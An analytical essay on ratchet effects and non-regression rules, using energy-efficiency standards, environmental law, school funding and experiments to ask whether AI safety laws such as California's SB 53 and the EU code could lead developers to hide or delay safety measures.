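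These examples show that the firms expected to benefit from stricter rules, but the evidence about their motives is weak. The claim that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon comes from an executive at Maytag, a competitor. DuPont would have profited from selling its substitutes even if the rules had done its competitors no harm.

Puller's model also implies that a regulator that can't commit to a standard may get more clean technology than one that can. A firm with a cost advantage knows that more research will bring a stricter standard, which will raise its rivals' costs. Under a fixed standard, research can lower the firm's own costs but can't raise anyone else's.

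This depends on the regulator tightening the standard. It may refuse if the new level would drive weaker firms out of business and leave the leader with too much market power. When the United States Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring every maker to match the most efficient one would raise antitrust concerns.

Whether a firm holds back also depends on the type of regulation. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* compares a pollution standard with a pollution tax for a monopolist whose regulator can't commit. Under a standard, the monopolist innovates less than it would if the regulator could commit, but under a tax it innovates more. A likely reason is that cleaner production gives the regulator grounds to tighten a standard, which hurts the monopolist, but to lower a tax, which helps it.

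### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has applied the ratchet principle openly since 1999. Under its Top Runner programme, the government bases the next efficiency standard for each type of product, such as refrigerators or televisions, on the most efficient model on sale. It allows for expected technical progress and leaves out models that rely on unusually expensive technology. Manufacturers then usually have three to ten years to raise the average efficiency of the products they sell to the new level.

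A strong fear of stricter standards would probably lead manufacturers to keep their best designs off the market, but they also have reasons to sell them. Suppose the best refrigerator on sale uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year, and one company could sell a model that uses 240. If it does, a new standard may require the company to average 240 across its whole range, including its cheapest models. But its competitors would face the same standard and may be further from meeting it, and the company can sell the better model for years before they have to catch up. *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) showed that an agency that has to update its standards as technology improves can encourage innovation by delaying the updates.

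Efficiency often rose by more than the government required. According to Japan's economy ministry, refrigerators improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, while the standard implied about 31 percent. Televisions improved by about 26 percent between 1997 and 2003, compared with an expected 16 percent. A manufacturer whose main concern was avoiding a stricter standard would have stopped close to the current one, like the Soviet manager who delivers 101.

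Puller's conditions suggest why. Several large manufacturers compete in these markets, the standard applies to all of them, and buyers care about electricity bills and can compare efficiency labels. A more efficient refrigerator therefore attracts customers straight away, while few diesel car buyers would notice how much nitrogen oxide their car emits.

However, beating the standards by a wide margin doesn't show that companies were doing their best, because manufacturers took part in the discussions that led to the standards and may have persuaded the government to expect too little. The ministry's figures also don't show how quickly efficiency would have risen if the government had set its standards without looking at the best product on sale.

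Manufacturers have responded strategically to Japan's efficiency rules in another way. Fuel-economy standards there were looser for heavier cars, and the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) found that car makers had made some models heavier to qualify for an easier standard. This is gaming the measure, as in Goodhart's law, and a company could do it without hiding any technology.

A better test for a ratchet effect would use launch dates. The government bases each standard on the products on sale when it surveys the market, so a company that feared the next standard could hold back a new model until after the survey. If many companies did this, unusually efficient models would appear soon after each survey and rarely just before it, much as the Chilean distributors' savings came after a price review and faded before the next.

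## Why a rule against backsliding can delay improvement

Governments adopt non-regression rules, which let a level of protection rise but not fall, because a school board or a polluter may quietly give up protection it once provided. In Weitzman's model, a poor year lowers the target, so a manager who once did too well can recover. Under a non-regression rule the level can't fall, so people have more reason to hesitate before they improve anything.

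### Promises and achievements

Some of these rules lock in what an agent promised, while others lock in what it achieved. The 2015 Paris climate agreement locks in promises. Under it, each country chooses its own climate target, and each new target must go further than the last. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, point out that countries know when they choose a target that they will have to raise it five years later. Suppose a country promises to cut its emissions by 20 percent and actually cuts them by 30. Its next promise has to exceed 20 percent, not 30, so the rule gives it a reason to promise less but not to cut less. An AI developer's published safety policy is also a set of promises. If a rule locked in only the policy, the developer could do more than it promised without adding to its duties.

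School-funding laws usually lock in the level of spending a district has reached. Under United States federal law, a school district generally may not spend less of its own money on special education than it did the year before. If the minimum is $10 million and the district spends $11 million, the next year's minimum is $11 million, even if the district never promised to keep spending that much.

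Discharge permits are a less clear-cut case. Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally barred American regulators from renewing a factory's or sewage plant's permit with looser limits. If the permit allows 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and the plant discharges only 6, the law by itself only keeps the limit from rising above 10. But the officials who write the next permit may take the 6 as evidence of what the plant can do and set the new limit there. The law then generally prevents them from raising it again, so a rule meant to preserve the plant's required limit now holds the plant to the lower level it achieved.

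### When a record becomes the minimum

A rule against falling below a past achievement can cause a stronger ratchet effect than the one in Weitzman's model. Suppose a factory's target always equals its best past result, with the same bonus of b per unit and interest rate of 10 percent as before. This year the manager could set a new record by making one extra unit.

The extra unit earns him b once. If he would never otherwise beat the new record, his target is one unit higher in every later year, and he loses b each year forever. At a 10 percent discount rate, that loss is worth b/0.1, or 10b, today. If he would have beaten the record next year anyway, he loses b in that year only, which is worth b/1.1, or 0.91b, today.

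| Years the record stands | Cost in later bonuses | Net value of the extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91b | +0.09b |
| 2 | 1.74b | −0.74b |
| 5 | 3.79b | −2.79b |
| For ever | 10b | −9b |

The 0.09b in the top row is the one eleventh of the bonus that a manager keeps when each year's output becomes the next year's target. An extra unit is always worth a little to him under that rule, but under the one-way rule it is worth making only if he expects to do at least as well the next year. The one-way rule is therefore little worse than ordinary planning for a factory that improves steadily. The danger is greatest for a factory whose results go up and down, because one lucky year can raise its target permanently.

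Unlike in Weitzman's model, the planners can't solve this with a larger bonus. Doubling b also doubles what the manager loses later, which makes a record that would stand for two years or more even less attractive.

Televisions in Japan's Top Runner programme provide field evidence of holding back under a similar rule. Gallier and Sturm report that the economists Amano and Ohashi (2018) found manufacturers limiting energy efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient models. Televisions still beat the standard, but perhaps by less than they would have if the best model had not affected later requirements.

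### When a step cannot be reversed

A non-regression rule can also delay improvements by an agent that has nothing to hide. The reason comes from the economics of irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Land left alone can still be developed later, but development is final, so someone who expects to learn more should be slower to develop the land than someone who doesn't, even if neither minds risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

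The OECD describes the value of waiting in such cases as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the decision maker is uncertain, can't reverse the step and will learn something useful in the meantime. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could not resell a specialised factory should build it only if the expected profit is enough to make up for losing the chance to wait and see. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their "option value" relates to the earlier idea.

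In these examples, the step is irreversible because of the nature of the land or the factory. A non-regression rule can make a step irreversible by law, even if it would otherwise be easy to undo.

Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 to a company in each of two periods. Running it costs 6 in the first period. In the second, it will cost 6 or 20 with equal probability, and the company will learn which before that period begins. The company's choices compare as follows, ignoring interest.

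| Choice | First period | Second period if the cost is 6 | Second period if the cost is 20 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, free to withdraw | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Adopt now, unable to withdraw | 4 | 4 | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the company may withdraw the safeguard later, it adopts it at once, because adopting now gains it 6 on average and waiting gains it 2. Under a non-regression rule, adopting now gains it only 1 on average, so it waits. It does so even though the safeguard would still be worth having on average under the rule, and would bring a net gain from the first day.

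Waiting is valuable only because the company learns the cost. If it had to decide today whether to run the safeguard in the second period only, it would expect to pay 13 for something worth 10 and would decline. If it waits, it can run the safeguard if the cost is 6 and decline if it is 20.

By waiting, the company gives up 4 in the first period and avoids a loss of 10 if the cost turns out to be high. So it waits whenever the chance of the high cost is above 40 percent. If the cost turns out to be low, how low it is doesn't affect the decision, because the company will have the safeguard either way. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. For example, if the low cost in the second period were 1 instead of 6, adopting and waiting would both be worth 2.5 more, and waiting would still be better by 1.

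The company in this example would wait even if the regulator knew every number in the table. That is the main difference from the ratchet effect, which disappears once the principal knows what the agent can do. The right to withdraw the safeguard would persuade this company to adopt it immediately, but it might not reassure a company whose main fear is that the regulator will learn how cheap safeguards are and demand more of them.

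### Pay rises that firms cannot easily take back

Wages provide some evidence of the irreversibility effect, although custom and morale protect them more than any law does. Employers seldom cut pay, and when the economist Truman Bewley asked them why, many said it would damage morale and make people work less well. Elsby (2006), in *Evaluating the Economic Significance of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, built a model on this finding. In the model, a pay rise makes a worker more productive, but a cut of the same size lowers productivity by more than the rise increased it, so a firm that raises pay and later has to reverse the rise is worse off than if it had left pay alone.

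A cautious firm should therefore give smaller rises. Elsby tested this by comparing periods of high and low inflation. When prices rise quickly, a firm can reduce the real value of wages by leaving them unchanged, so a generous rise is less risky. Large rises should then be even larger than when inflation is low. Elsby found this pattern in American and British data.

Earlier researchers had assumed that firms' reluctance to cut pay did not affect the rises they gave. On that assumption, the reluctance seemed to add up to 1.5 percentage points to real wage growth. Once Elsby allowed for smaller rises, the estimate fell to no more than 0.15 points, because firms made up for nearly all of the cuts they avoided by giving smaller rises when times were good.

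These firms were not hiding their ability from anyone, so the result supports the irreversibility effect and not the ratchet effect. But caution explains only part of the result. A firm that didn't cut pay last year starts this year with higher wages, so it needs a smaller rise to reach the level it wants, even if it ignores the future. Elsby's estimates combine the effects of both causes.

### School budgets and discharge permits

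A school district that receives a one-off windfall of $1 million faces a choice much like the factory manager's. If it spends the money on extra therapists for pupils with disabilities, it may have to find another $1 million every year to maintain that spending. It can avoid this by spending the money on something the law doesn't protect.

The federal law softens the problem with several exceptions. A district may reduce its spending when it has fewer pupils with disabilities, when experienced staff leave voluntarily, or when it has finished paying for a costly long-term purchase such as equipment. The last exception gives a district with a windfall a reason to buy equipment rather than hire therapists, even if therapists would help the pupils more.

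Maryland has a similar law for general school funding, which normally requires a county to give its schools at least as much per pupil as it did the year before. County officials have argued that this discourages them from ever giving more than the minimum. They would like more freedom over their budgets, so their claim is weaker evidence than a measured drop in spending. If they are right, the cause is mainly the irreversibility effect, because school budgets are public and counties worry about having to keep up the payments after their tax revenue falls.

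With discharge permits, the reason for delay depends on how officials set the limits. A plant manager may refuse a tighter limit offered in exchange for permission to expand because he doesn't know whether new equipment will work as well in ten years (the irreversibility effect). If officials instead set limits from the plant's own monitoring data, he has a reason to run the plant less cleanly than he could (a ratchet effect).

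The Clean Water Act also has exceptions, and one of them gives managers less reason to delay improvements for fear of being stuck with a limit they can't meet. If a plant installs the equipment its permit requires, runs it properly and still misses the limit, the regulator may loosen the limit to the level the plant achieved. This exception doesn't help a plant that can meet the limit, but only at a much higher cost than it expected.

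### Landowners who felled timber early

The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the southern United States, nests in old pines. If it settles in a private forest, the Endangered Species Act restricts what the owner may cut. Until then, the owner may freely cut trees that would suit the bird. Under guidelines issued in 1985, owners had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the timber income lost on a typical 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

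In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) examined whether owners in North Carolina cut their trees early to avoid this. They used records of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 and counted the known woodpecker colonies near each one. They estimated that a stand of 50-year-old pines had a 44.1 percent chance of being harvested during that period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171, the average for the area where the birds were most common.

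Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think most owners probably changed nothing and a few changed a lot. One landowner, Ben Cone, lowered the age at which he harvested his pines from 80 years to 40. Altogether, Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of mature pine to avoid possible restrictions. Under ideal conditions, those acres might have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

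The link with nearby colonies was statistically significant for birds within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5 miles, where the estimate was less precise. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* separately found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands.

The effect may also depend on how strictly the government enforces the law. A later draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. By then officials had become more flexible and had begun to offer safe harbours, agreements that make an owner responsible only for the birds already on his land. But the data for the 1990s came from a survey of 530 landowners, while the earlier data came from forest plots, which may partly explain the different results.

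These owners were protecting their freedom to harvest later, so the study supports the irreversibility effect. They would have had the same reason to fell their trees even if officials had known the value of every tree. But they went further than the company that waits to adopt a safeguard. The company takes on no duty until it acts, whereas a landowner who did nothing could become subject to the rule if woodpeckers settled in his forest, so he had to destroy the habitat to stay free of it.

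### Contributions that may not fall

Laboratory experiments can show how people behave in the same situation with and without a one-way rule. Gallier and Sturm put 340 participants into groups of four. In each of five periods, everyone divided an endowment between a private account and a common fund that benefited the whole group. In some groups, members could contribute whatever they liked, while in others, no one could contribute less than they had in the period before.

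On a scale where 0 is the selfish choice and 100 is best for the group, participants without the rule began at 49 on average and those with it began at 11. By the last period, contributions had fallen to 29 without the rule and risen to 32 with it. The rise came too late to make up for the cautious start, so the average over all five periods was 40 without the rule and 22 with it. A stricter version, which required each contribution to be higher than the last, gave similar results.

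Gallier and Sturm call this a ratchet effect because participants gave less at first to avoid higher minimums later. But participants couldn't learn anything about someone's ability to pay from a large contribution, since they all had the same endowment and knew it. They seem to have feared that others would take advantage of them and that they couldn't cut back in response. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people hesitate when they can't cut back than that they hide what they can do.

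A second experiment, with a simpler game and 368 participants, was less discouraging. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) found that, in the first round, people who made one decision per round contributed 46.4 out of 100 without the rule and 20.9 with it. By the fifth round, they contributed 11.1 without it and 35.6 with it. Over all rounds, they averaged 31.5 without it and 28.7 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Here the rule mostly moved contributions from the early rounds to the later ones.

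In some older experiments, participants pledged more when they could raise their pledges but not lower them. Gallier and Sturm cite Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001), who let participants revise their pledges continuously until a round ended. This is probably because each participant could raise a pledge a little and see whether the others followed, knowing that the others could not back out. A generous pledge also did not bind anyone in the next round.

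### What the rule prevents and what it discourages

Supporters of non-regression rules can reply that backsliding does real harm, so preventing it may be worth some delay. By the last round of the 2024 experiment, contributions had almost collapsed without the rule and were three times as high with it. A school district short of money may be tempted to cut services for a small group of pupils whose parents have few votes. A regulator may loosen a large employer's permit when the employer threatens to leave. In each case, the rule protects people who have little influence over the decision.

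The company in the earlier example also considers only its own benefit from the safeguard, which is 10 per period. Suppose the public gains another 15 per period. If the safeguard's cost rises to 20, the company would withdraw it, even though the total benefit of 25 still exceeds the cost. The public would want the company to keep the safeguard, and a non-regression rule would make it do so.

Waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, because an accident may happen while the company is still learning what a safeguard will cost. Arrow and Fisher's own example gave a reason to preserve land, and the OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. The possibility of permanent harm is therefore a reason to adopt safeguards early and keep them in place, but a non-regression rule may keep them in place at the expense of early adoption.

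The rule's effect on protection depends partly on how many companies already have the safeguard when the rule begins. Suppose many companies face the costs in the earlier example, and only some already run the safeguard. Without the rule, a company that already has the safeguard would keep it in the second period half the time. The rule makes the company always keep it, which adds half a period of protection on average. A company without the safeguard would, if there were no rule, adopt it now and keep it half the time, providing one and a half periods of protection on average. Under the rule, that company waits and adopts the safeguard in the second period half the time. This provides only half a period on average, so the public loses a full period of protection.

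In this example, a non-regression rule increases total protection only if the companies that already have the safeguard outnumber the others by more than two to one. The ratio would be different over more periods, or if the high cost were less likely. In general, the rule works best where most useful measures are already in place, and worst in a young field where most have yet to be adopted.

Judging such a rule requires comparing the protection it stops agents from withdrawing with the protection it leads them to delay, avoid or destroy. The comparison should also account for timing, because the same average contribution is worth less if it comes after the danger has passed. Some of the measures that the rule preserves will no longer be worth the money and effort they take, even to the public.

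The measures that agents keep are much easier to count than the ones they never adopt, so a rule can look more successful than it is. The opposite error is also possible. Lueck and Michael could estimate how many acres owners felled early, but not how much of the protected forest owners would have cut without the Endangered Species Act. They therefore could not say whether the law had left the woodpeckers with more or less habitat on private land.

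## Which AI safety rules tie future duties to present performance

An AI developer has reason to fear a ratchet only if what it does now will become what it must do later. A rule can make this happen automatically, as school-funding laws do, or officials can tighten the rules after seeing what developers achieve. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. The state laws hold developers to their public promises. The European code also calls for them to keep up with the best safety methods available, which brings it closer to a ratchet.

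### What California makes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

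The framework has to address ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and protection of unreleased models against theft, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. It holds developers only to what they promise, even if they have been doing more. Suppose a developer promises outside experts 20 working days to test each new model, and in practice gives them 40. It can later cut the time to 20 days without breaking its promise. If it allows only 10, it has broken its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

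The developer can also change the promise to 10 days. If the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this term. The developer doesn't need any official's approval, and the law doesn't specify what counts as a good justification. A developer that promises too much can therefore reverse the promise by publicly explaining why, so it has much less reason to hesitate before making one.

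Breaking a promise may also cost less than keeping it. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. If each day of testing delayed sales worth $500,000 in profit, skipping 10 promised days would save $5 million. Damage to the developer's reputation could matter more than the fine.

California also limits how much the developer has to reveal. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The summary might reveal the 40 days of testing, but the developer doesn't have to list safeguards it could use but has chosen not to. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good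 faith. The law also protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the public, but unused safety capacity is not by itself either of these.

Because the law asks developers to describe how they approach each topic, they have considerable freedom to word their frameworks as promises or as public goals. A court can check whether a developer kept the promise "We will give outside experts 20 days." But a developer that wrote "We aim to give them 40 days" and tried but failed to do so could argue that it had still followed its framework.

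### New York's office and the Illinois audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Developers must comply with their own frameworks and may change them on the same terms as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

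New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. Large developers must send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. From 2028 the office will report to the governor and legislative leaders each year and may recommend changes to the act. California's Department of Technology will also make yearly recommendations, but only on which models and developers the law should cover.

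This gives New York a body that can learn what developers do and ask for stricter rules, rather like the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model but with narrower powers. It can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The act doesn't expressly let it set minimum safeguards, so even if it learned that developers could easily manage 40 days of testing, requiring it would probably take new legislation.

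Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the compulsory audits as a significant step beyond the other two laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

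Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, including whether it has followed its own framework. In the example, the auditor would check that the experts got their 20 days. Compliance doesn't depend on whether 20 days are enough, so the audit doesn't make the 40 days binding either.

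But the auditor would probably find out about the 40 days, because the developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The auditor doesn't have to report how far the developer exceeded its promises, but these provisions don't stop the state from using that information if it appears.

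A federal standard could replace some of these duties. Illinois will let developers meet its requirements, including the audit requirement, by following federal rules that the state considers substantially equivalent. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 establishing a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary. Taking part in it doesn't satisfy the Illinois audit requirement.

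### What "state of the art" means in the European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing the code is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could begin enforcement.

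A developer that signs the code must follow its own framework, as in California, but must also keep that framework "at least state-of-the-art". The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. A framework that was good enough last year may therefore need changing because someone else has found a better method.

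Once a model is on the market, its developer must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must then make any necessary update without undue delay. The code doesn't give companies years to catch up with the best, as Japan's Top Runner programme does, but it also sets no numerical standard, so developers can argue about what the state of the art is.

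The requirement is stricter for measuring risks than for reducing them. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test their models, analyse how harm could occur and estimate how likely and severe it would be. Their safeguards must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose. Safeguards can be best practices, state-of-the-art measures or something newer. According to the code's preamble, developers will often need at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with something less advanced.

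A developer that invents a better test for dangerous capabilities will therefore raise other developers' duties fairly directly. If it invents a better safeguard, the others must adopt something comparable only where their own risks call for it. A better test can also affect models already on sale, because if it gives a developer reason to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, the developer must reassess the risks and update its report to the EU's AI Office.

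For most risks and testing methods, the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period. If one developer showed that testing for 40 days reveals serious dangers that 20 days would miss, its competitors would find it hard to defend a 20-day test as state of the art. If the extra 20 days revealed nothing new, the competitors could keep their shorter tests.

A standard based on the best method is harder on a leading developer than one based on a group average, which some of Cardella and Depew's workers faced. When a leading developer improves a method, it can raise the standard by the full amount of the improvement. A developer far behind can improve without raising the standard, so only the leaders would have this reason to hold back.

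### What developers can keep private or reduce

The definition doesn't settle whether the state of the art includes a method known to only one developer. Still, the AI Office would probably learn of any such method the developer used. Before releasing a model, the developer must normally give the office a report describing all the safeguards in place. The report must also outline any new or materially improved safeguards the developer intends to use in future versions and more advanced models.

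But a developer doesn't have to list measures it could take but doesn't plan to. A developer that keeps a promising safeguard in the laboratory might therefore reveal less of its safety capacity than one that uses it.

Developers may also drop safeguards that are no longer necessary, or replace safeguards with cheaper ones that work equally well. The preamble says that such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art. Developers can change their frameworks if they record how and why, and they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change.

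Expense alone would be a poor reason for removing a safeguard, because the framework must remain at least state-of-the-art and the developer may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has justified. Other developers may keep using a better method after one company abandons it, and the published research remains available. The industry standard is therefore likely to rise much more often than it falls, even though the code contains no rule against lowering it.

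### Comparisons with earlier models

The code also lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code's publication. The developer must also know it in detail and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. In practice, developers will often use their own earlier models, because competitors are unlikely to share enough information about theirs.

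A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

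A developer that meets these conditions has fewer duties. For example, it no longer needs independent outside evaluators for the risk concerned, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. The comparison thus rewards a developer for matching an earlier level of safety, without requiring it to improve each time.

It can still give the developer a small reason to avoid voluntary improvements. Suppose an earlier model has two safeguards, although one would have made its risks acceptable. The developer now wants to release an equally capable model with only one. If removing the second safeguard could materially increase the risk, the new model isn't "similarly safe", and the developer must meet the full requirements. The earlier level isn't binding, because the developer may still release the model if the risks are acceptable, but falling below it means more work. The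 developer can avoid that work if it has another suitable reference model with only one safeguard.

### When a competitor's conduct lowers a duty

One developer's actions can also relax the duties of others. Under the European code, a developer doesn't have to meet the commitment to protect a model from theft if a more capable model is freely available to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. A company that releases a powerful model this way therefore frees the developers of all less capable models from the commitment, whether or not the released model is safe.

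A developer can write a similar condition into its own framework. Suppose it promises 20 days of testing but reserves the right to test for only 10 if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If the developer later uses that clause, it is still following its framework, so it would probably not break its promise under the state laws. It might not have to publish a justification either, because it hasn't changed the framework.

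Such a clause would give the developer less protection under the European code. The developer would still have to test its own model adequately and find the risks acceptable, however little testing its competitors did. The code allows a framework to describe how governments or other outside parties influence release decisions, but the developer must still keep the risks acceptable.

### How the rules compare

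The table applies to large developers of the most capable models, and in Europe to those that have signed the code.

| Rule | Does a promised level become binding? | Does an achieved level become binding? | Can the developer lower either level? | Does one developer's performance raise others' duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Not directly, but the method may become part of the state of the art | Yes, if the framework remains state-of-the-art and the risks acceptable. It must record how and why it changed the framework | Yes, when it advances the state of the art |
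| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes. It must publish a material change to its framework and a justification within 30 days | No, but the framework must describe how the developer approaches industry best practices |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes, on the same terms as in California | No, but a state office can recommend changes to the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | Yes, on the same terms as in California | No, but the framework must describe how the developer approaches industry best practices |

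None of these four texts contains a binding non-regression rule. The closest is the European requirement to keep a framework "at least state-of-the-art". This sets a minimum based on what the whole field has learned, so a developer well above the minimum may lower its standard towards it, and another may have to improve even if it has never lowered its standard.

A small change could turn the state laws into non-regression rules. They already distinguish material changes to a framework from minor ones, so a legislature could forbid material changes that reduce protection. In the example, the developer could no longer lower its promise from 20 days to 10. It could still go back from 40 days to 20 in practice, because the law would protect only the promise. A rule that made the 40 days binding would need a reliable record of what each developer had achieved, which the Illinois audits might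 help provide.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Even without such a rule, lawmakers can turn a voluntary practice into a duty, as they have with safety frameworks. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature noted that the major AI developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". But not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, so the state required every large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The New York bill contains a nearly identical finding.

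This is an example of the ratchet principle, since lawmakers based a new requirement partly on what leading companies had shown they could do. It doesn't show that any company held back as a result. Companies that already published frameworks had done much of the required work, so they had less left to do than competitors that hadn't. Like Whirlpool with its efficient refrigerators, they might even welcome the requirement.

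Later safety measures could go from voluntary to required in the same way. If several developers began giving outside experts 40 days to test each model, a legislature could cite this as industry practice and require it of everyone. The present laws don't commit lawmakers either way, so a developer deciding whether to make a voluntary improvement has to guess how future legislatures will respond.

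## Whether AI developers would hide safety capacity or delay improvements

A non-regression rule would make a developer's future duties much easier to predict. Suppose a law said that a developer may never give outside experts less time to test a model than it gave them for the last one. A developer that allows 20 days but could manage 40 would know that allowing 40 once would require it to allow at least 40 for every later model. It might not disclose that it could manage 40 days, or it might delay trying to.

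The argument that developers would respond in this way has five premises:

1. Safety that a developer shows today raises what it must do tomorrow.
2. The added duty costs the developer more than it gains by showing what it can do.
3. The developer can hide its safety capacity, or postpone an improvement, without outsiders noticing.
4. The rule-maker cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.
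5. Customers, staff, investors and courts do not reward visible safety enough to make up for the added duty.

Hiding depends on all five, because a developer conceals the 40 days only if the regulator would use that knowledge against it. Delay depends on less, because the irreversibility effect means that a developer with nothing to hide may still wait to learn what 40 days of testing will cost in two years, if the rewards for acting now are not too large. Unlike a developer that hides, one that delays can say openly that it is waiting.

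### When visible safety becomes a duty

If a rule locked in whatever level of safety a developer achieved, any visible improvement would raise the developer's later duties. Present laws don't do this, since the American states hold developers only to their promises and the European code follows the state of the art. But lawmakers can also choose to base requirements on what developers already do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, had hoped that governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation. He concludes from policy discussions since then that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them has tried, because officials care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry.

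His account supports the premise, but he also hopes that companies will adopt more and more measures that don't slow them down, and that regulation will then require them. Unlike the manager in Weitzman's model, who never wants a higher target, a developer might want one if its leaders care about the risk itself or if the new requirement also applies to competitors.

The rule-maker probably can't promise to ignore what it learns, because a non-regression rule applies automatically to what a developer has revealed. But a later legislature can repeal the rule. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, describes one way this could happen: the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for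 safety frameworks. A developer that expects a non-regression rule to last two years has much less reason to hold back than one that expects it to last twenty.

### What a duty costs and what visible safety earns

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and brings in $15 million a year from customers who value it, as long as competitors lack it. After two years, the law requires the safeguard from every developer for the next five, and customers stop paying extra. Ignoring interest, the developer gains $10 million in the first two years and then spends $50 million. If no one else would have prompted the law, going first costs it $40 million overall. But a competitor might have introduced the same safeguard, in which case the developer would pay the $50 million without the early gain. If the chance of that is above 80 percent, the developer does better by going first.

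A non-regression rule, by contrast, binds each developer to its own past level and leaves competitors free to go without the safeguard. If customers continue to value the safeguard, the developer keeps its extra $5 million a year. If they dislike it, the developer must keep it even as they leave for competitors. For an unpopular safeguard, a developer may therefore be better off under an industry-wide duty than under a non-regression rule.

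Some safeguards are unpopular with customers. Karnofsky mentions some who complained when Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests, and others who asked for exemptions. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports a survey in which almost 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text as AI-generated. Customers may feel differently about other safeguards, such as protection of their data.

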